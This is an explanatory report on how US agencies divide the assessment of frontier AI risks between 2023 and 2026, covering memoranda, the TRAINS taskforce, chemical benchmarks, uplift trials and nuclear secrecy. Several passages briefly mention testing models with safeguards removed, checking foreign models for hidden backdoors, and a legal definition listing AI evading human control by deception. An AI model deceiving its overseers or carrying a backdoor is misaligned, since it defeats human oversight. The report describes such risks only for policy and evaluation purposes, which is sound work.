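# How national security agencies divide the work of assessing AI risks: defence, energy, homeland security and their academic partners

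## Which agencies assess AI risks, and what they assess

Since 2023, the US government has divided the work of assessing AI risks among the Departments of Commerce, Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, with a smaller part for the health agencies. These agencies examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Officials fear that such a model could help someone make a weapon, break into a network or damage infrastructure, so testers try to learn what it can do and how well its safeguards work before the company releases it to the public. Companies take part in these pre-deployment evaluations voluntarily.

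### Two jobs under one name

Officials use "risk assessment" to mean both finding out what hostile users could do with a commercial model and checking that an AI system is fit for an agency's own use. They call the second job test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Correct, complete answers to questions about toxic chemicals improve a model's result in an accuracy check but worsen it in a misuse test.

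Under the White House's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024, the testing centre at the Commerce Department was to examine commercial models, while an agency that wanted an AI system for national security work had to evaluate that system itself. President Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which deals mostly with the government's own use of AI. Under the new memorandum, the vendor itself counts as a risk, and agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable a system that soldiers depend on, or materially change it without federal approval. Trump also gave the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of War (the Defense Secretary's newer title) 120 days to produce standard methods for the testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) of national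 security systems. The Secretary was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency.

Civilian agencies follow an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The memorandum focuses on "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must apply a set of minimum practices to such a system or stop using it, although its chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The National Law Review's summary of those practices lists pre-deployment testing first, which here means testing before an agency uses a system rather than before a company releases a model.

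Comprehensive testing of many AI components is no longer feasible for military test teams, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), because outputs are hard to predict, small input changes can alter results, some models are opaque, and developers keep changing the system during testing. The department wants testers involved during development, and wants them to supplement trials with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about how software behaves. It has also asked industry for a common test harness, software that would run the same government-defined tests on any vendor's system, as ExecutiveGov reported in *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*. The limits on military testing also apply to misuse tests, where failing to get a dangerous answer with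 some prompts doesn't show that every prompt will fail.

Testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV) and misuse testing share some techniques, such as red-teaming, in which testers play the part of someone who wants to misuse or break a system. Two officials at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Jonathan Spring and Divjot Singh Bawa, class red-teaming as a subset of TEVV, ExecutiveGov reported. Testers of frontier models also use it to check whether the models give help with weapons. The clearer difference is that an agency uses TEVV results to decide whether to use a system, while a company uses misuse test results to decide whether to release a model, and with what safeguards.

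### What each agency knows

At the Commerce Department, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) assesses AI risks. It develops measurement methods and technical standards but does not regulate. Its testing centre, which has been renamed twice, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is industry's main point of contact in the government, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also evaluates foreign models, including for hidden backdoors.

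The centre's budget is $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), so it could hardly employ specialists in every kind of weapon. It draws on other agencies instead, through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

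The Energy Department holds the nuclear secrets, and its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the country's weapons and works against the spread of nuclear weapons. According to the department's *AI* page, NNSA leads the testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk on behalf of the whole government. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Jill Hruby, then NNSA's administrator, claimed in the department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) that no other federal agency merges science and national security in the same way.

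Much of that science happens in the department's 17 national laboratories, ten of which joined the taskforce at its start. The government owns these large research institutions, but outside contractors staff and run all but one. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design nuclear warheads, and Sandia engineers their non-nuclear parts. All three use supercomputers to simulate weapons the country no longer test-fires, and such machines can also run a frontier model on site.

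The 16 contractor-run laboratories are federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs). A university, a non-profit or sometimes a company runs an FFRDC for a government sponsor, under limits on outside work. The centre may not compete with private firms for ordinary federal contracts, and in exchange it gets access to government and company data that an ordinary contractor would not. This arrangement suits AI testing because the tester may need to keep secret weapons information and a company's unreleased model at the same site. The Defense Department also sponsors FFRDCs, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and universities take part in the work in other ways too.

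The NSA covers cyber operations. It has experience breaking into foreign networks and defending American military systems, and it runs its own classified networks. Executive Order 14409 shifted cyber testing towards the agency in 2026. By August, the NSA had a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme, and a top official wanted access to "all" models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

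CISA belongs to the Department of Homeland Security and works with the mostly private owners of power grids, pipelines, hospitals and other infrastructure. The department also has specialists in defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The 2024 White House memorandum gave Homeland Security an advisory role in chemistry and biology, helping to judge whether a proposed classified test was feasible and to interpret the results. Because a correct answer alone does not give an attacker a weapon, interpreting the results includes judging whether the answer removes an obstacle that would have stopped the attacker.

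No single agency leads the assessment of biological risks from AI as NNSA does for nuclear risks. The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, joined the taskforce at the start and can supply knowledge of pathogens and laboratory practice. But Commerce leads the unclassified biological testing, and under the 2024 memorandum Energy, Homeland Security and Commerce were to plan the classified testing together.

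Several bodies changed their names during this work. In September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (ExecutiveGov, *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*). The new term covers the same technologies, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The renamed CDAO runs many of the Defense Department's AI programmes, which continue as before.

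| Name at the start of 2025 | Later names |
| --- | --- |
| US AI Safety Institute (AISI), Commerce | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), June 2025; CAISSI, autumn 2026 |
| Department of Defense | Department of War, a title in official use since September 2025 |
| Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), Defense | Super Intelligence Office, 13 November 2026 |
| AI Safety Institute, Britain (UK AISI) | AI Security Institute (still UK AISI), February 2025 |

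### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose a company has finished a new model, and the Commerce centre wants to know whether it would help somebody make a chemical weapon.

Evaluation starts with an access agreement between the centre and a developer. In May 2026 the centre, then called CAISI, signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements cover tests before and after release, including tests in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies may take part.

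The company then gives the testers a version of the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. The ordinary version would refuse many of the questions. Users find ways round safeguards after release, so the testers want to see what the model can answer without them. For nuclear tests, the 2024 memorandum also provided for fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, to find out how far a determined user could improve the model's performance.

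The next step is to define a threat scenario, which specifies the attacker, such as one person with a chemistry degree, a small budget and no professional laboratory. This choice matters because a model that is no use to a state weapons programme may still help a lone beginner a lot.

The testers turn the scenario into questions or practical tasks. One example is DualChem, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI built with CAISSI and released in October 2026. FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that it consists of 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts selected the questions, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, so that a chemist with legitimate aims might ask them too. Scale withholds the data because a model trained on it can score well from memory.

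A computer can mark multiple-choice answers, but a specialist has to check written procedures for any missing or mistaken step that would make them fail in a real laboratory. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. They were generally about 50% accurate on the dual-use questions, and the best scored roughly 67%. In most cases, the models answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dual-use.

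The danger a model adds depends on its uplift, which is how much it adds to what a person could already do with other sources. A score of 67% doesn't measure uplift, because the attacker could also use a search engine and a textbook. To measure it, testers need a baseline. They might give one group of volunteers the internet and another group the internet plus the model, set both the same tasks, and keep the graders from knowing which group did which work. If, in a hypothetical trial, the first group gets 20% of the steps right and the second gets 35%, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Trials like this are slow and expensive. Comparing the model's score with the scores of human experts is quicker, but it gives weaker evidence about what a beginner could do.

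When testing ends, the testers give the developer their findings and any advice on reducing the risk. They also share the findings with other agencies through the taskforce. Because the agreements are voluntary, the developer decides what to change.

### Secrecy and the answer key

All of this depends on a grader who knows the right answer and is allowed to write it down. For many questions about nuclear weapons, almost nobody outside the government's programme meets both conditions.

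The reason is a legal category called Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified. For most other secrets, an official has to decide to classify the information, but Restricted Data needs no such decision. The government has long held that it is secret from the moment it exists, even if the person who worked it out never saw a government document.

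An AI developer might ask its model which of four changes would make a certain crude nuclear weapon design work, but it would be unable to write the answer key needed to grade the response. Its physicists may have an opinion from published research, but they cannot check it against weapons data, and a full solution might itself be Restricted Data, which they have no authority to hold or circulate. A university professor without a security clearance has the same problem, and to both the professor and the developer, a fluent wrong answer looks much like a correct one.

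A cleared weapons scientist at a national laboratory can write the answer key for a test of an AI model, but cannot send it to the company that made the model. Telling the company that its model answered a question correctly would also reveal the answer. Total scores reveal answers too, though more slowly. If two answer sheets differ on only one question and one scores a point higher, the difference shows which answer is correct. The results sent to the company therefore have to be less detailed than an ordinary test report.

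So the model has to be moved to where the secret information is kept. This is a classified environment, meaning premises, computers and networks that the government has approved for secrets of a given level. It has no connection to the public internet, and only people with the right clearance and a need to know can enter. The 2024 memorandum directed NNSA to develop facilities that could run tests with Restricted Data, and the technical and legal means of moving companies' models into them. Companies also have reason to be careful about the move, because a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are among their most valuable trade secrets.

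Assessing other risks requires fewer of these arrangements. A company's engineers can see whether an attempted break-in works on a test machine, and the NSA can add knowledge of real targets and of the methods foreign services use. Much of chemistry and biology is in the open literature, although intelligence about what particular groups have tried is not. The 2024 division of labour followed these differences fairly closely. Commerce led the unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and other agencies were to add classified ones. Commerce did not lead on nuclear risk.

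Secrecy only partly explains which agencies assess which risks. Companies may find a standards body easier to deal with than an intelligence agency, and NNSA would have the best weapons physicists whatever the law said about their data. But expertise alone would leave room for a second opinion. Secrecy prevents uncleared scientists from checking NNSA's judgment of whether a model raises a nuclear concern, because they cannot see the correct answers used to assess it.

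## 2023 to September 2024: the first assignments to Energy, Homeland Security and Defense

President Biden first divided this work among the departments on 30 October 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). Its fourth section contains all the assignments on weapons, cyberattacks and infrastructure. Other sections cover subjects such as visas and civil rights.

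Much of that section concerns "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that perform very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make or acquire a CBRN weapon, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

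| Who | Task | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commerce, through NIST | Guidelines for red-teaming, and benchmarks for harmful capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity | 270 days |
| Commerce | Require developers of the largest models to report on them | 90 days |
| Energy | Plan for tools and testbeds to evaluate AI models | 270 days |
| Homeland Security | Study of how people could misuse AI to make CBRN weapons | 180 days |
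| Lead agencies for infrastructure | Risk assessment for each sector, repeated every year | 90 days |
| Defense and Homeland Security | Trial of AI for finding and repairing flaws in government software | 180 days, with a report after 270 |

Several departments shared the work on biological risks. Commerce was to write benchmarks, Energy to build tools, Homeland Security to produce a study, and Defense to commission another from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. Biden had divided the work by type of product rather than type of weapon, and he didn't name a lead agency for each risk until a year later.

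Energy had the widest technical task. Its tools had to cover nuclear, biological, chemical, infrastructure and energy-security threats, as well as the spread of nuclear weapons. They also had to assess "near-term extrapolations" of AI capabilities, so that the tests would still be useful for the next models. The department also had to develop guardrails and consult companies, academics, civil society groups and outside evaluators. It had to carry out the plan only as far as its existing budget allowed.

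Defense's main task was to try out AI systems, such as large language models, on finding and fixing weaknesses in military and intelligence systems. Homeland Security had to do the same for the rest of the government. Each department then had to tell the White House which flaws it had found and fixed. This work was closer to checking whether AI was fit for an agency's own use than to assessing misuse by outsiders, although a model that can find flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker.

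The White House wanted companies that make custom DNA to screen their orders for dangerous sequences. Homeland Security was also to design stress tests for that screening and report the results every year. These tests concern a later stage in making a weapon, when someone who already has a design needs a supplier for the material.

### The reporting duty and the charge of overreach

Biden also told Commerce to require regular reports from AI developers so that the government would know what they were training. Developers had to describe their training plans, who held a model's weights, how they protected those weights, and how the model had performed in red-teaming, but they did not have to hand over the model. Until NIST wrote its red-teaming guidance, they had to report the results of any tests they had run themselves on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence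 events and self-replication.

The duty applied at first to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second had to report those too. *The AI Executive Order*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of the time, at 1,979 trillion operations per second. A cluster at the threshold would therefore have contained about 50,000 H100s. At full theoretical speed it would have reached 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days, though real training runs more slowly.

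Biden cited the Defense Production Act of 1950 as his legal authority to impose duties on private companies. Governments have mostly used the act to make manufacturers fill government orders first, and sometimes to pay for extra capacity. The administration argued that the threat from AI to national security justified using it, according to Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024). Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, replied that there was no national emergency on AI.

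Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, set out the legal objection in his testimony to a House subcommittee, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Chilson, 2024). He argued that Congress had passed the Act to secure supplies for national defence, and that the United States had no shortage of AI. Biden himself, he noted, had written that AI's capabilities were advancing rapidly. The closest legal basis Chilson could find was section 705, which officials usually use to survey industrial capacity before they spend money on expanding it. He also objected that the reporting duty was "ongoing", so the supposed emergency had no end. Twenty state attorneys general had sent Commerce a similar complaint the month before.

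Other critics raised practical worries at the same hearing, transcribed in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Nancy Mace, who chaired it, doubted that Commerce could protect the companies' secrets, since hackers had broken into the commerce secretary's email the year before. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the order made developers submit to government-run red-teaming. The order's text required companies to report test results, but it did not require them to let the government run the tests.

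Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat at the hearing, answered that Congress had left a vacuum. It had passed only 31 laws so far in its two-year term, he said, about half of them to name post offices, and none of the 28 AI bills under discussion was likely to pass. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution agreed that Biden had turned to the 1950 Act because Congress had not legislated. That explains why he acted, but it doesn't expand the powers the Act gave him. Section 705 gave him a better argument because it lets a president demand information from industry, though it was unclear whether he could use it to learn about a product's dangers rather than its supply. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the dispute over it.

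Even Chilson accepted that a president could tell departments to gather information and to manage their own use of AI. By that reasoning, most of the agencies' work, including Energy's tools, Homeland Security's study and the infrastructure assessments, did not depend on the Defense Production Act.

### Infrastructure, sector by sector

The infrastructure assessments were due first, in January 2024. The government sorts critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, such as water, energy and food, and each has at least one lead federal agency. These agencies had to explain how AI might make their sectors more vulnerable to breakdowns, physical attacks and cyberattacks.

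CISA coordinated the work and in December 2023 sent out a template that sorted the risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems that infrastructure depends on, and failures in the design or use of AI. For example, criminals fooling a bank's fraud filter would belong to the second group, and a design mistake that made the filter block honest customers would belong to the third.

Nine agencies handed in 17 assessments on time. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, compared them with six steps drawn from federal guidance on risk. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), all 17 fully identified how their sectors used AI or might use it, 15 fully explained their methods, and 16 fully identified measures to reduce the risks. But only one estimated the likelihood of any threat, and none combined likelihood with the size of the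 harm to give a level of risk.

Without that last step, an agency cannot rank its risks. A frequent fault in a water company's billing software might deserve less money than a rare failure that contaminates the supply, but a list of risks alone doesn't show how they compare. GAO found that, for the same reason, no agency had fully matched its safety measures to its risks.

The agencies cited the 90-day deadline, among other reasons. GAO attributed much of the problem to Homeland Security's guidance, which had not fully covered all six steps. CISA revised the template in August 2024, but GAO found that it still did not fully cover likelihood. The department agreed to fix this.

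In April 2024, Homeland Security and CISA published guidelines for the owners and operators of infrastructure. According to SoS-VO's *DHS Publishes Guidelines and Report to Secure Critical Infrastructure*, the guidelines used the same three groups of risk and added a four-part strategy for reducing them, based on NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

### Homeland Security's report on weapons

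The study of CBRN weapons went to Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which normally trains and equips police, border officers and others to detect dangerous materials. The office finished its 24-page report in late April 2024, and the department made it public on 21 June, according to MeriTalk.

Mary Ellen Callahan, the assistant secretary in charge, told the Washington AI Network (2024) that her staff had talked to every major developer of large language models, and to foreign allies, trade associations, think tanks and academics. She said they then circulated their findings among other agencies several times.

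The staff concentrated on chemical and biological weapons. Callahan explained to Nover in *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* that AI was further along in those fields and that some models had already taken in chemical and biological formulas. Energy was writing a separate, classified report on nuclear and radiological threats, so Homeland Security was already leaving nuclear risk to Energy before Energy formally had the lead on it.

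Callahan's main finding was that AI had "not yet" made it easier to create a chemical or biological threat. She expected it to lower the barriers for everyone, including attackers, and wanted standards in place before then. She told Nover that the physical work was still hard, with many steps between an idea and a weapon. Her office wanted to stop an attacker at any of those steps, so a model's refusal to answer was only one possible defence.

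The office was less sure that laboratory work would remain an obstacle. According to Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024), it said that "cloud labs", which run experiments for customers over the internet, might let an attacker develop parts of a weapon remotely and perhaps anonymously. It also thought that gaps in American biological and chemical security rules, combined with wider use of AI, could make deliberate and accidental harm more likely.

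These were expert judgments. When the interviewer asked how the office had put the report together, Callahan described consultations but no experiments. The order had asked for an evaluation of what models could do, which could have included uplift trials. A developer or a biologist may well have a sound opinion about whether a model helps, but consultations don't produce a measurement that anyone can repeat a year later, so the "yet" in Callahan's finding is hard to test.

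The office recommended that the government write standard questions for language models and set thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses", according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. It also wanted a common framework for outside testing before a model's release and for reporting hazards afterwards. Evaluators who passed background checks or held security clearances could receive government training on particular materials and methods of attack.

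The office also proposed criteria for keeping some sensitive data, such as genetic sequences linked to disease or toxicity, out of public databases that developers use to train models. It recommended stronger protection for model weights and tighter limits on access to specialised design tools. It also suggested "safe harbour" rules, so that scientists could report a danger, even one they had created, without fear of prosecution. None of these recommendations was binding, and Callahan did not ask for new legal powers at first.

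Callahan's office also advised against having the government red-team private models, preferring to give companies guidelines and benchmarks for testing their own. Callahan had seen the weakness of this approach as a lawyer advising companies on self-regulation in internet advertising. Everyone had signed the same vague promises and applied them differently, she said, which led to a race to the bottom. Common standards were meant to prevent a repeat, but she did not say who would check that companies met them.

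The report's description of AI models is now out of date. Axios' *DHS* (2024) reported that some chemical and biological models of early 2024 had high failure rates and produced made-up information. By October 2026 chemistry had DualChem, a test of the kind the office had asked for, though it had no official danger threshold. The best model answered about two-thirds of DualChem's questions correctly, so Callahan's "not yet" is no longer evidence that current models are safe.

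### The AI Safety Institute

Callahan expected another new body, the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), to pass on her office's advice to developers in an unclassified form that they could use. The administration had announced AISI in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit in Britain and set it up inside NIST. AISI was to develop tests, evaluations and guidelines for advanced AI but, like NIST, had no power to regulate.

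Agencies also had little money for the work. Republicans complained that Biden had claimed too much power, while others complained that he had assigned tasks without funding them. Axios' *AI executive order looms over underfunded agencies* (2024) cited a Stanford count of 150 requirements on federal agencies. The heaviest load fell on NIST, whose buildings needed nearly $900 million of overdue repairs. Agencies could hire AI specialists, but engineers in Silicon Valley were hard to recruit.

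A group of senators asked for $10 million to start the institute and expected NIST to spend it on staff, testing environments and joint research, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024). Jeanne Shaheen, who chaired the Senate subcommittee responsible for the money, called the amount a reasonable start. Carl Holshouser of TechNet, an industry group, called it "inadequate". Congress then let NIST spend up to $10 million a year on the institute but cut the agency's overall budget by more than 10%, as Public Knowledge (2025) and other groups complained in a letter to the House.

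FedScoop's *NIST would ‘have to consider’ workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through* (2024) reported that NIST had stopped hiring and filling gaps after the cuts and was spending $6 million on the institute. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told Congress in May 2024 that the agency was still "on target to meet all" of the order's deadlines, but that it would be very hard to keep evaluating models without more money. Her reply answered only part of the objection, because the infrastructure agencies had also met their deadline and none of them had measured the level of risk.

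The institute still needed models to test, because the reporting duty could produce a company's test results but gave government testers no access to the model. On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute would also work with each company on evaluating models' capabilities and dangers, and on reducing those dangers.

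Both agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding (Jackson, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024). The institute had nothing stronger to use, because no law required developers to hand over unreleased models, so it built on safety promises that leading developers had made to the White House in 2023. *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (Reuters, 2024) reported that California's legislature was about to vote on a bill to regulate AI broadly, which may have given the companies their own reasons to cooperate.

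The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart, UK AISI, to suggest ways both companies could make their models safer. NIST's announcement set no minimum time for testing before a release.

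## October 2024 to January 2025: a lead agency for each risk

The agreements of August 2024 gave the AI Safety Institute (AISI) access to two companies' unreleased models, but nobody had settled which agency should test such models for which risk. Biden settled this on 24 October 2024 by signing the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (National Security Memorandum 25; White House, 2024). Section 3.3 divides the work by risk, rather than by product as in 2023, and names a lead agency for most risks.

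A memorandum of this kind is an instruction from the president to his own departments. It doesn't bind companies, and a later president can replace it, as Trump did in June 2026.

### Section 3.3, clause by clause

Paragraph (c) made AISI the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing. Commerce, acting through AISI, was to lead unclassified testing of models before their release. The tests covered cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", which is roughly a model's ability to carry out harmful plans by itself. Where appropriate, they also covered privacy, discrimination and free expression. The paragraph assigned nuclear risk to Energy instead. Paragraph (d) left agencies free to test any product they were considering buying.

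Paragraph (e) set AISI's deadlines. Within 180 days it had to test at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation", and publish guidance and benchmarks. If AISI or any other agency concluded that someone could use a model to significantly harm public safety, AISI had to tell the developer. AISI also had to report to the president each year on its findings and on how good its methods were.

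Paragraph (f) dealt with cyber, nuclear and radiological risks. The NSA's AI Security Center had to develop rapid classified tests of how much a model could speed up cyberattacks. NNSA only had to "seek to develop" its nuclear tests, but its requirements were more detailed and included automated tests, a way for human experts to question a model, and secure facilities. Every agency that ran or paid for a safety test had to send AISI the results within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. Paragraph (g) covered classified work on chemical and biological threats.

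| Risk | Lead agency | Supporting agencies | Classified? | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber, biological, chemical, autonomy | Commerce (AISI) | Others as needed | No | Two models tested by 22 April 2025 |
| Cyber | NSA | AISI | Yes | Able to test by 21 February 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy (NNSA) | AISI, NSA | Both | Able to test by 21 February 2025; first evaluation by 22 April; first yearly assessment by 21 July |
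| Chemical and biological | None named; Energy, Homeland Security and AISI plan together | Defense | Yes | Roadmap by 22 May 2025; pilot facilities at Energy by 21 July |
| Infrastructure | Homeland Security (CISA), applying AISI's guidance | AISI | Not specified | Continuing |

Biden's term ended on 20 January 2025, so all of these dates fell in his successor's term. The work also depended on money from Congress, because the memorandum applied only "subject to the availability of appropriations".

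### Why nuclear risk went to Energy

Biden gave no reason for keeping nuclear risk out of AISI's remit, but his instructions to NNSA suggest that secrecy was one. NNSA's facilities had to be able to run tests using Restricted Data, the nuclear secrets that the law protects from the moment they exist. In its yearly assessment, NNSA also had to recommend any steps needed to stop unauthorised disclosure of such data under the Atomic Energy Act. The administration seems to have expected that a test could produce secrets as well as use them.

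That would explain why NNSA was given the unclassified nuclear tests as well as the classified ones, although AISI led unclassified testing for cyber, chemical and biological risks. An AISI tester without the right clearance might ask a model a harmless question about reactor fuel, then a follow-up, and receive a correct detail of a weapon design. The tester might then have Restricted Data on an ordinary office computer, with no way to tell. An NNSA scientist could recognise the detail and would have a lawful place to store it.

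Secrecy is a weaker explanation for how radiological risk was assigned, because hospitals and factories use the radioactive materials that a radiological weapon would spread, and much of the relevant physics is in textbooks. The parenthesis in paragraph (c) excludes only "nuclear" risk from AISI's tests, and the word "radiological" doesn't appear until paragraph (f). Perhaps the drafters wanted to keep related expertise together, since NNSA already helps to secure radioactive sources.

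### Who owned chemical and biological risk?

Commerce led unclassified tests for chemical and biological risk, but classified tests largely lacked a lead agency. Paragraph (g) orders "the United States Government" to advance classified tests, without saying which part of it. Energy, Homeland Security and AISI had to write a roadmap, Homeland Security had to give advice, and Energy had to set up a pilot project with suitable facilities. No agency had a deadline for running a classified chemical or biological test, whereas NNSA had to finish its first nuclear evaluation within 180 days.

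The day after Biden signed the memorandum, the Department of Energy said its new duties included coordinating chemical and biological assessments across the government. The memorandum gave the department a smaller role. It was one of three planners and would own the pilot facilities.

Planning first made sense because the tests could be mistaken for work on offensive weapons, and the roadmap had to include safeguards against that. The United States has signed treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, and a secret programme in which government scientists ask an AI model how to make a pathogen more dangerous could look like a breach. Nuclear weapons don't raise this problem because the country openly possesses them. But Biden could have named a lead agency and still asked it for a plan, so the need for caution doesn't explain why he didn't name one.

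### The TRAINS Taskforce

On 20 November 2024 AISI announced the TRAINS Taskforce, a group to bring these agencies together. The memorandum contains no order to create it. Biden had ordered a different coordinating group, under the AI chiefs of the Defense Department and the intelligence director's office, but that group dealt with the agencies' own use of AI, and Commerce was not a founding member.

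AISI chaired the taskforce. According to NIST, the first members were:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health
- the Energy Department, with the Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River laboratories

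It covered nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Biden's division of labour did not list conventional military capabilities separately. Members were to develop new tests together, assess risks jointly and hold red-teaming exercises.

Pacific Northwest sent Jessica Baweja, a research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who led the laboratory's investment in generative AI, according to PNNL (2024). Baweja expected to help evaluate models before their release. Hodas wanted to find the strengths and weaknesses of new AI so that the government would know which safeguards it needed.

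The taskforce had no budget or statute of its own, and each member lent staff, equipment and money. Such a group can still be useful. An NIH biologist can check an answer key that AISI's computer scientists couldn't write, two laboratories can agree to score their tests the same way so that their results are comparable, and members can decide who should see a new model first.

The taskforce couldn't give orders. Its chair couldn't make the NSA run a test, make a company hand over a model, or delay a release. National laboratories charge their scientists' time to particular programmes, so if AISI wanted a month of a Los Alamos physicist's work, some programme had to pay for it. If two members disagreed about a result, they had to persuade each other or take the matter to the White House. AISI's main source of leverage was probably its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, because another agency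 that wanted to see an unreleased model had good reason to work with it.

Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* reported that AISI's future was in doubt because Trump, who had won the presidential election two weeks earlier, had promised to repeal Biden's executive order.

### One model's route through the agencies

Imagine that a company offers AISI an unreleased model six weeks before its planned launch, and that everyone follows the memorandum to the letter.

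AISI spends two weeks on unclassified tests. The model is good at finding software flaws, and it scores about as well as specialists on some biology questions. AISI tells the company and the president's national security adviser, and asks the other agencies to look further.

The NSA wants to test the model against the kinds of networks that foreign states attack. The company has to consent again, because classified testing is also voluntary. The NSA has up to 30 days after finishing to send AISI its results, and may have to remove details that AISI's staff or the company are not cleared to see.

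NNSA needs a copy of the model inside a classified facility. It must complete its first evaluation within 30 days of the model becoming available to it "at an appropriate classification level", and then has up to 30 days to share the results. If AISI's own tests take two weeks, lawyers and engineers take another four weeks to arrange the transfer, and NNSA uses all the time it is allowed, AISI learns the outcome on day 102. The company planned to launch on day 42, and the memorandum doesn't require it to wait.

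AISI thinks someone should repeat the biology test with classified information about real threats. Homeland Security can say whether this is feasible, and Energy may have a room for it. Neither has a duty to carry it out, so the test will happen only if the taskforce's members agree among themselves to do it.

The agencies may disagree about the results. The NSA might be worried, for example, while Homeland Security thinks no known group could make use of the model. If either agency concludes that the model could seriously harm public safety, AISI has to pass the warning on to the company. But the memorandum has no common threshold for a dangerous result and no rule for weighing one agency's concern against another's doubts. AISI delivers the findings and recommends safeguards, and the company decides whether to add them, postpone the launch or go ahead.

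This arrangement let specialists judge the subjects they knew and prevented any single office from holding up a product for years. But each agency was responsible only for its own test, so no agency was responsible for the model as a whole.

### The joint tests with Britain

AISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, had already tried out the unclassified part of this route. They tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released two days before Biden signed the memorandum, and then OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) pointed out that the institutes ran separate tests in parallel, although the work was described as "joint". They discussed their methods with each other and gave the companies their early findings before the models were released.

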